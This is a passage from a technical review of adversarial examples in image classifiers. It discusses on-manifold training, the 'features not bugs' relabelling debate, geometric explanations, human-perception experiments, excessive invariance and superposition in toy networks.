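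Success is also ambiguous, because DiffPure adds noise in every direction and can mask a small on-manifold change as easily as an off-manifold one. If DiffPure restores the right answer, we learn that the perturbation was too weak to survive the noise, but not that it was off-manifold.

### Training on an exact manifold

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) avoided the estimation problem by changing the pictures to fit the manifold. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they found the generator code whose output looked most similar and replaced the photograph with that output, keeping the original label. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all exactly on the generator's manifold. This manifold differs from that of photographs, but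 there is no doubt about which changes are on it.

They trained ResNet-50 networks in several ways. Adversarial training used PGD with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value. On-manifold adversarial training changed the generator's code instead, by up to 0.02 per number, and the search for each change took either one step or five. The combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the two losses together:

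loss(G(w) + δ, y) + loss(G(w + λ), y),

where w is the image's code, δ is the worst pixel change found and λ is the worst code change found. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Training | No attack | PGD | On-manifold attack | Fog attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 19.8% |
| On-manifold, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 11.1% |
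| On-manifold, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 22.4% |
| Combined | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 31.8% |

On-manifold training raised accuracy against on-manifold attacks from almost nothing to 27.5%. It also improved accuracy on clean images, as Stutz and colleagues had found, but had essentially no effect on accuracy against PGD. Adversarial training improved accuracy against PGD but helped only slightly against on-manifold attacks. If PGD's perturbations were mostly small moves along the manifold, on-manifold training should have helped much more against them.

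The result doesn't show what full on-manifold robustness would achieve, because none of these networks came close to it. Even the best misclassified nearly three quarters of the images under on-manifold attack.

The combined method kept most of both benefits. It also did better against attacks not used in its training, such as artificial fog and perturbations with an L2 limit, where its accuracy was 51.4% compared with 42.0% for adversarial training. Some of this gain may come from more varied training, since the method uses two kinds of adversarial example at every step. The pattern was similar with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. Adding on-manifold examples raised its accuracy from 8.9% to 26.8% under the on-manifold attack and lowered it from 46.1% to 42.6% under PGD.

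Lin and colleagues then tested the same networks on the original photographs, which the generator can't reproduce exactly. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 67.2% without any attack. This mismatch means a purifier can lower accuracy just by replacing a picture with its reconstruction. One-step on-manifold training nearly removed the gap, with 79.2% on the photographs, but it still scored only 0.2% under PGD, compared with 34.6% for the combined method.

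These figures are from the September 2020 preprint. The version that Lin and colleagues published at NeurIPS uses a larger code space, which makes photographs easier to represent. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet figures for PGD and latent-space attacks match the first two rows of the table, so the two papers are best treated as one piece of evidence on this point.

### How robust classifiers are now

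Adversarial training remains the standard defence. Carlini plotted the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time and found that it rose steadily until 2020, then levelled off over the next four years. If the earlier trend had continued in a straight line, it would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk. One of the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared in March 2026 reached 71%, while an ordinary network gets about 95% of clean images right.

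ImageNet is harder. Lin and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached only 38.9%, even with ten broad classes and half the perturbation limit usual for CIFAR-10. Larger networks have since done better than this mid-sized one from 2020, but robustness still tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) call balancing the two a long-standing challenge and say the underlying principles remain poorly understood.

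### Learning from wrong labels

The second intervention leaves the perturbation in the picture and asks what another network can learn from it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it depends on the true class, so that, for example, every cat gets the same wrong target.
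3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the classifier gives the target label. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.5.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, which looks wrong to people.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

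| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-label result is lower than the random-label one but more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible objects would have learned the wrong label for every class and scored close to zero. To get 43.7%, the new network must have relied heavily on the perturbations, and what it learned from them must also apply to clean images.

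Ilyas and colleagues explain this by defining fragile evidence. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary changes each image in the worst way allowed. Suppose one input is always 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. It identifies the class perfectly, but a change of 0.2 reverses it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such an input because it doesn't distinguish fragile evidence from robust evidence.

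On this account, adversarial perturbations work largely by reversing evidence that predicts the label. This would also explain why they transfer between networks, since different networks learn to use the same evidence. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

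In a companion experiment, the researchers removed the fragile evidence from the training images. For each image x, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to x, then gave it x's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust on the original test set. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a standard design or training method alone therefore can't explain the lack of robustness, because the same methods produced a robust network when the data changed.

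The relabelling experiment can be reconciled with the idea that perturbations are off-manifold, because a perturbation can be almost perpendicular to an estimated manifold and still carry evidence about the label. If a pattern predicts the labels of clean images, those images must differ in it, so it can't be exactly perpendicular to the directions in which they vary. But the difference may be tiny. The beaks in Haldar and colleagues' example vary little and still separate birds from insects, and an autoencoder with a short code might well leave out such a pattern.

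### Three objections

*Distill* published several responses to the paper, with replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks had learned from faint traces of robust features. For example, PGD may make a dog slightly bluer when changing it toward "airplane", and when the labels are random, a network can learn from even a slight association. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on those alone. Trained on the random-label images, it reached 23.5% on the clean test set, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure.) Trained on the fixed-label images, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh concludes that the fixed-label result is more reliable, and Engstrom and colleagues say they designed that version partly to rule out leakage.

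*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argued that the perturbations weren't necessary. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of MNIST digits. Wallace calls this distillation because a model's mistakes contain information about how it works, which lets a second network partly copy it.

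Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying features is what they had in mind, and that it could produce an accurate network only if the copied features were useful. The two experiments also differ in how information about the first network could reach the second. In Wallace's experiment, the first network chose the labels. It may have called a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, and the second network could learn from that label that green suggests frogs. Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels without consulting a network, so information about the first network could enter only through the perturbations. Wallace's result shows that a network can learn a lot from wrong labels, but it doesn't account for what the second network learned from the perturbations in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

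*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most important objection. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network and no others. The search raised the target network's confidence in the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starts, confident in the right one. These perturbations fooled the target network about as often as PGD's did but hardly ever fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with them. In the table, "shifted" accuracy is the share of clean test images to which the new network assigned the wrong label that had been paired with their true class in training.

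| Perturbation | Fooled target network | Fooled a new network | Accuracy after relabelling | Shifted accuracy after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned from the visible objects rather than the perturbations, as a person would have. So another network can learn almost nothing about clean images from some adversarial perturbations. Even with PGD under the L-infinity limit, the network followed the visible objects more often than the perturbations, 40.4% to 23.7%. The strength of the effect that Ilyas and colleagues found depends on the details of the attack.

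Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile evidence. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 was robust after its first pass through the data, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer.

Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they claimed only that many adversarial examples exploit useful evidence, not that all do, so fixing a network's faults won't be enough. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, since the perturbations don't transfer and other networks can't learn from them. That seems right, so it is fairly clear that PGD's perturbations exploit both useful evidence and the network's faults, and that the part other networks can learn from is closely tied to the part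 that fools them.

### The same result as geometry

Shamir and colleagues offer an explanation in which the perturbations need not carry fragile evidence. In their picture, the images lie on a horizontal sheet, and the decision boundary dips slightly below the cats and rises slightly above the other class, guacamole. An attack moves each cat down through the boundary and each guacamole up through it. The displaced images, with their labels swapped, form a new, warped sheet. A second network trained on these images first brings its boundary close to the warped sheet and then bends it around the new labels. In their drawing, the resulting boundary lies almost exactly where the first one did, so the second network classifies clean cats correctly.

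A two-input example shows what this depends on. Let the first input, s, be 1 for cats and −1 for guacamole, and let the second input, the height h, be 0 for both. The first network's score is 0.2s + h, and it answers "cat" when the score is positive. An attack lowers cats to h = −0.4 and raises guacamoles to h = 0.4, which reverses both answers, and we swap the labels to match. The original score and the rule −s both fit the relabelled data perfectly, but the original score is right about every clean image and −s is wrong about every one. The linear rule with the smallest weights that separates the two classes by a fixed margin is close to −s, with weights on s and h in the ratio of −1 to 0.4.

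The geometry therefore allows the result but doesn't guarantee it. The network must also rely on the small change in height over the much larger difference in s. In the dimpled model, it does so because the boundary first comes to lie close to the images. Ilyas and colleagues instead suppose that the small change resembles something the network would have learned from clean images anyway.

Nakkiran's perturbations are a problem for the purely geometric reading. Nakkiran designed them to step only off the manifold, and they cross the first network's boundary, as Shamir and colleagues' explanation requires. Yet the second network learned the equivalent of −s. Images have thousands of vertical directions, and two networks can be vulnerable in different ones. The drawing can't show this case because it has only one vertical direction, which every network must share. However, Nakkiran didn't measure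 the angle to the manifold, so we don't know whether these perturbations are more perpendicular to it than PGD's. Shamir and colleagues say that their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict Ilyas and colleagues'.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another source of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

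### Evidence or artefact

Even if the fragile patterns do predict labels, they may not be properties of cats and guacamole. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has relied on too simple a choice between signal and noise, and borrows a third category, the artefact, from signal processing.

A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact produced by the light and the lens together. The scene contained no row of bright discs, but the flare isn't noise, because we can use it to predict where the sun was. Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we add up a finite number of smooth waves to build a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows exactly where the jump is, but makes the signal look higher than it is. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found might be similar products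 of real images and the way deep networks process them.

The relabelling experiment can't rule this out. An artefact that reliably appears with a class would help a new network classify clean images, just as a real property would, if the new network processes images in a similar way. Buckner does not conclude that the patterns are artefacts just because people can't see them. Some birds, for example, see colours in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

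Buckner suggests three ways to make progress. The first is to classify the patterns and find out which design choices produce each kind, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to a particular step in the generator. The second is to check whether very different methods find the same pattern. The five designs that learned from the fixed-label images are a start, but they were all neural networks for images, so they may share artefacts. The third is to change the pattern in the world. If other things we care about change as a result, the pattern is probably more than an artefact. This test suits protein folding, one of Buckner's main examples, better than cats, since it is unclear what it would mean to change a faint pixel pattern in a real cat.

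Whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on our purposes, as Buckner admits. A film director, for example, may add lens flares deliberately. A pattern that people can't see is a liability for a classifier that has to agree with them, whether or not the pattern is real.

### Why robust networks have meaningful gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels can be displayed as an image that shows how to change the input to raise that score. This image looks like static for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one it tends to follow the outlines of the object, as Tsipras and colleagues first noted. Repeated steps along the adversarially trained network's gradient can produce crude pictures of the class. This is odd because the adversarial training objective has no term for recognisable gradients.

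Ilyas and colleagues show how this can happen with two classes of normally distributed data, centred at μ and −μ with covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ, which puts a large weight on any direction with little variance. Adversarial training enlarges the learned variances by the same formula as in Xiao and colleagues' model. The smallest variances grow by the largest factor, so the fragile, low-variance directions lose most of their extra weight.

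With μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.001, the ordinary gradient is (1, 100), about 84 degrees from the line joining the two class means. If the attacker faces a penalty of 1 per unit of squared perturbation length, the robust gradient is about (0.38, 0.10), less than 9 degrees from that line. Following it turns a typical member of one class into something like a typical member of the other. The network also loses some accuracy because it relies less on the second input, which was fragile but useful.

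In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the effect directly in terms of the manifold. They call a network off-manifold robust if random changes off the manifold affect its output much less than random changes in all directions. They prove that, for very small changes, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies nearly along the manifold. This follows because a small change u alters the output by about ∇f·u, so if the network barely responds to off-manifold noise, the off-manifold part of its gradient must be small.

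Since the two properties are almost the same thing, the real question is why adversarial training should produce either. It limits sensitivity in every direction and knows nothing about the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues' answer is that the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. In a simplified version of robust training that penalises the squared length of the gradient, the penalty splits into two parts,

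λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖².

Reducing the first part makes the labels harder to fit, while reducing the second does not affect the fit to the training data, so the second should shrink first. The argument is informal, and they say they have no rigorous proof for neural networks. It is exact in the linear case, because a penalty on the weights removes any weight component perpendicular to the data.

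Researchers trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at different strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold's tangent plane. With little or no robust training, random changes off the manifold affected the output more than changes of the same size along it. This agrees with Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, in which the average on-manifold direction mattered slightly less than the average direction overall. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed. At high strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

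They also compared each network's gradient with the score of a diffusion model, which points towards more probable images. As robust training got stronger, the similarity rose, peaked while the networks were still accurate, and then declined. It was therefore highest for networks that were insensitive to changes off the manifold but still sensitive to changes along it.

The relevant surface may be smaller than the data manifold. Backgrounds vary in real photographs, but an ideal classifier ignores them if they have nothing to do with the label. Srinivas and colleagues prove that such a classifier's gradient lies only along what they call the signal manifold, the part of the variation that is relevant to the label. To test this, they added a meaningless letter A to MNIST images. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained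 one was much less sensitive to it by comparison.

This account seems hard to reconcile with Ilyas and colleagues' fragile evidence, because an ideal classifier would use every pattern that predicts the label, including the invisible ones, and its gradient might then look like static. The conflict is smaller given what Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with. They used the diffusion model's score for images with added noise (standard deviation 0.5 on CIFAR-10), which weakens faint patterns more than bold ones. A network whose gradient matches that score has learned the structure that survives the noise. Their similarity measure also relies on another network's activations, so it may miss faint patterns that a classifier could still use.

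## Whether people still see the same object

Most work on attacks assumes that people would still give a perturbed photograph its original label if the change stays within a size limit. Experiments with human participants suggest that this is mostly true for attacks on ordinary networks but fairly often false for attacks on the most robust ones.

### Photographs seen for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. People make mistakes at that speed even on clean photographs, which makes small effects easier to measure. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 levels, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The attack targeted ten networks at once, each with an extra layer that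 blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each photograph was clean, carried the adversarial perturbation, or carried the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down version has nearly the same statistics but changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial photographs than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the adversarial photographs than on the controls with the upside-down perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase in errors over the controls at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

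The extra errors might only mean that the adversarial perturbation hides an important detail, such as the edge of an ear, which the upside-down version leaves visible. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb an image of an airplane towards "dog" and ask participants whether it showed a cat or a dog. Participants picked the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, which damage to the image alone wouldn't explain. The bias was statistically significant only when participants answered quickly.

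When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people with no time limit, people mostly still recognised the original animal. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They concede that some of the effect in the brief-viewing experiment may come from hidden detail.

### Choosing between two perturbed images

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and a more sensitive test. Participants looked at two perturbed versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose based on the object alone. The table gives examples of the three designs. The last column shows how often participants chose the predicted image, in percentage points above 50%, averaged over the four perturbation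 sizes.

| Participants | The two versions | Question | Bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat perturbed towards "cat", and the same cat perturbed away from it | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like, in other blocks) | 5 to 7 points |

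The first design has a weakness, because a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The mirrored perturbation in the second design matches the original perturbation in size and statistics, but the two may not be equally noticeable. The third design is the most convincing, because participants' choices changed with the question. If they had preferred the less damaged image, they would have picked the same one whichever question they heard.

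Even a change of two levels had a small but reliable effect. In the third design, participants chose the predicted image on 52% of trials at that size, while a network not used in the attack chose it on 85.3%. The average bias at two levels was about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. When people had to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even at 16 levels, so these perturbations meet the requirement that the label stay unchanged.

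The bias is also relevant to Buckner's suggestion to check whether very different methods find the same pattern. Human vision differs from image classifiers far more than one classifier differs from another, so a shared response makes it less likely that the patterns are purely artefacts of neural networks. But Veerabadran and colleagues attacked several networks together, which favours patterns the networks share over patterns specific to one network. In another of their experiments, participants also preferred images made with self-attention networks to images made with convolutional ones. The perturbations from self-attention networks follow the edges of objects more closely.

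The results of such experiments depend a lot on which answers people can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate a network's label for images designed to fool it, including ones that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argued in response that the agreement was weak and came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement dropped to near chance when the experiments controlled for which images were shown and which answers were available.

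### Short routes between categories

The effects are much larger when the attacked network is robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to sort the photographs into nine categories, including dog, bird and crab. They perturbed the photographs using an ordinary ResNet50 and versions they had adversarially trained.

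With an L2 limit of 30 and a network trained against perturbations of up to 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect at the same limit. Moving the photograph a distance of 30 towards a random photograph of the target category also had almost no effect. That distance is less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs, and the result probably looks like a faint double exposure. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

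These changes are small compared with the distance between photographs, but not compared with standard attacks. A common ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows an L2 norm of at most about 6.

Gaziv and colleagues call the routes they found "wormholes". If the images at the end of these routes are plausible pictures of the new category, then the manifolds of different categories come much closer together than the distances between photographs suggest, and short on-manifold routes connect them. This would fit Srinivas and colleagues' finding that the gradients of robust networks lie mostly along the manifold. A perturbed image at the end of such a route isn't adversarial by Stutz and colleagues' definition, because its correct label has changed.

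However, people can choose "bird" from nine buttons even if the picture wouldn't pass for a photograph of a bird. When the search started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target category even more often, 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. The experiment therefore shows that small changes to a photograph can change people's answers, but it is less clear whether the changed images stay on the manifold.

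Robust networks are also an imperfect guide to where people place the boundaries between categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures using four networks and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice did so 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

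The low figure for the networks follows from the experiment's design. The two networks in a pair always disagree, so whenever one matches a participant, the other doesn't, and the average over all four has to be 50%. The experiment could still have found one network that usually agreed with people, but it didn't. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These pictures are harder than ordinary photographs because Reznik and colleagues chose them to divide robust networks, but people still agreed on them much more often than the networks did.

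### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

If attacks on robust networks can change what people see, standard tests may be counting those networks' correct answers as errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10 and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified all 2,629 perturbed images and rated their confidence.

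An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the successful attacks and 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

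The human raters classified about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly on average. If they also classified correctly every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues treat this figure as a rough ceiling for the benchmark. Their projections of how robust accuracy grows with model size and training data also level off near 90%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, so invalid images explain only part of the gap between networks and people.

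The 90% ceiling could be too low, because people also misclassified some of the clean versions. Those errors come from the tiny size of CIFAR-10 images and have nothing to do with the attack. The ceiling could also be too high, because the attack searched only for this network's mistakes. An attack on a classifier that matched human judgement perfectly would look for a change of label near all 10,000 images, including the 7,371 that the raters never saw, and might find many more such changes. The estimate is also provisional because there were only three raters, all from the research team.

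*A Note on Implementation Errors* (2025), which covers attacks against multi-resolution self-ensembles, reports similar cases on CIFAR-100. Perturbations within 8/255 appear to turn a house into a road and a sea into a mountain, though this is the researchers' own impression of the pictures.

Deciding whether a label has changed takes many judgements per image, because people disagree about images between two classes. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) set out to measure the full spread of people's answers to artificial digits. After excluding inattentive participants, it had 123,000 answers from 246 people across 19,952 images, or about six answers per image. If 60% of people would call a digit a 5, a sample of six has a standard error of 20 percentage points. Stutz and colleagues' definition requires knowing which label is more probable, and six answers are too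 few to determine that reliably for a single borderline digit.

### Changing the object while the answer stays the same

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. The network computes a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, plus many other numbers not used for classification. They combined the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same result on an ordinary ResNet-152.

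They blame the standard training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label. To illustrate, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that identified the digit. A ResNet learned to classify the training images perfectly, but misclassified 74% of test images that lacked the pixel.

Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, and without one this error isn't really separate from the usual kind. Suppose a network calls a picture of an 8 a "3". That mistake is an example of this error if the change started from a real 3, because the object changed and the answer didn't. The same mistake is an example of the usual kind if the change started from a correctly classified 8, because then only the answer changed.

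Large changes can also remove the object without replacing it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for perturbations above a minimum size that keep the network's original answer. On CIFAR-10, a network stayed almost fully confident after perturbations with an L2 norm of about 16, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of the perturbed images. Adversarial training gave no protection. The human evidence is a pilot with five people, so the comparison relies mostly on other networks. An unrecognisable picture has no correct label, so the problem is the network's confidence rather than its choice of class.

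*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) required each altered picture to have a new, recognisable label and the change to stay within a size limit. For each MNIST digit, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mix of altered and clean digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

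| Change to the digit | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | not reported |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tried these digits on a network proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's digits at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it also covers changes that turn a 3 into a 5, so the network still labels the changed digit a 3.

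Training against larger perturbations made this error more common. Among digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) had reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

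Such networks can still score well on MNIST because its images are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 even after large perturbations, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues made such shortcuts less useful by shifting and rotating the training digits. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

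### How one limit fails in both directions

Tramèr and colleagues start with a photograph of a goldfinch and replace the bird with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm leaves the picture looking the same. A network trained to ignore every change with a norm up to 20 has to label the pineapple a goldfinch. With a limit of 18, the network can still mislabel the noisy goldfinch, which people would label without difficulty.

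The problem remains under a different norm. Under an L-infinity limit of 16/255, a perturbation can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while people see nothing meaningful in random noise of the same size.

A distance avoids both failures only if it places every picture with the original's label closer to the original than any picture with a different label. We could then classify any picture correctly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore at least as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

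## What happens to internal variables when the features are known

People can judge whether a perturbed picture still shows a panda, but we can't infer from their judgments what the network's activations encode when it classifies the picture as a gibbon. There are roughly three possibilities. In a readout error, the activations still encode the panda, and only the last step, which turns them into class scores, goes wrong. In a full switch, the activations become those of a real gibbon photograph. In an unnatural state, they take on a combination of values that no real photograph produces. Layers may also differ, since early ones could still encode the panda when later ones have switched.

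Researchers usually tell these apart with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. If a probe trained on clean pictures still detects the panda, and replacing the network's last step corrects the answer, the evidence supports a readout error. For a full switch, the activations would have to be indistinguishable from those of real gibbons on any test, not just the network's own. An unnatural state would be supported by activations far from those of every real class, or by features active together that real pictures almost never activate together.

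A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Jacobsen and colleagues' reversible network is an extreme case, because its internal numbers determine the whole input picture. Some readout could therefore recover the panda no matter what label the network gave. To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change that variable and see whether the output changes.

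### Features that share directions

This is hard to test in a photograph classifier, because nobody has a complete list of its features. In small artificial networks, researchers choose the features themselves. Most of the work linking such networks to adversarial examples concerns superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose that a layer has two numbers, and that the network encodes "fur" as the direction (1, 0) and "wheels" as the direction (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. A furry animal gives the activations (1, 0). The readout for fur is 1, but the readout for wheels is 0.5, although there are no wheels. This false signal is called interference. In general, the readout of feature j is

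aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1.

Two features could avoid interference by lying at right angles, but that would leave no room for a third. Overlap does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. In the example, the network could ignore any readout below 0.6.

An attacker can combine many small overlaps between features. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising all 100 by 0.1 raises the first feature's readout by 1, as much as if that feature were fully present. Real inputs would hardly ever raise all 100 together.

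### The first link to adversarial examples

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) was the first paper to connect superposition with adversarial examples. Its toy network compresses a list of features into fewer hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Without superposition, the weights connecting the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small.

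The 100-input classifier had similar stray weights, but those served no purpose. In the toy network, they are a side effect of storing extra features, so even unlimited training data might not remove them.

Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, which leads the network to store more of them, and attacked the network with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input norm. The network's vulnerability more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

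A possible reason is that superposition increases the combined size of the weights connecting the inputs to each reconstructed feature. If n directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, the squares of these weights add up to n/m for each feature, compared with 1 without superposition. Ignoring thresholds, the largest squared error that an attack of fixed length can cause in a feature is therefore proportional to n/m, the number of features per dimension.

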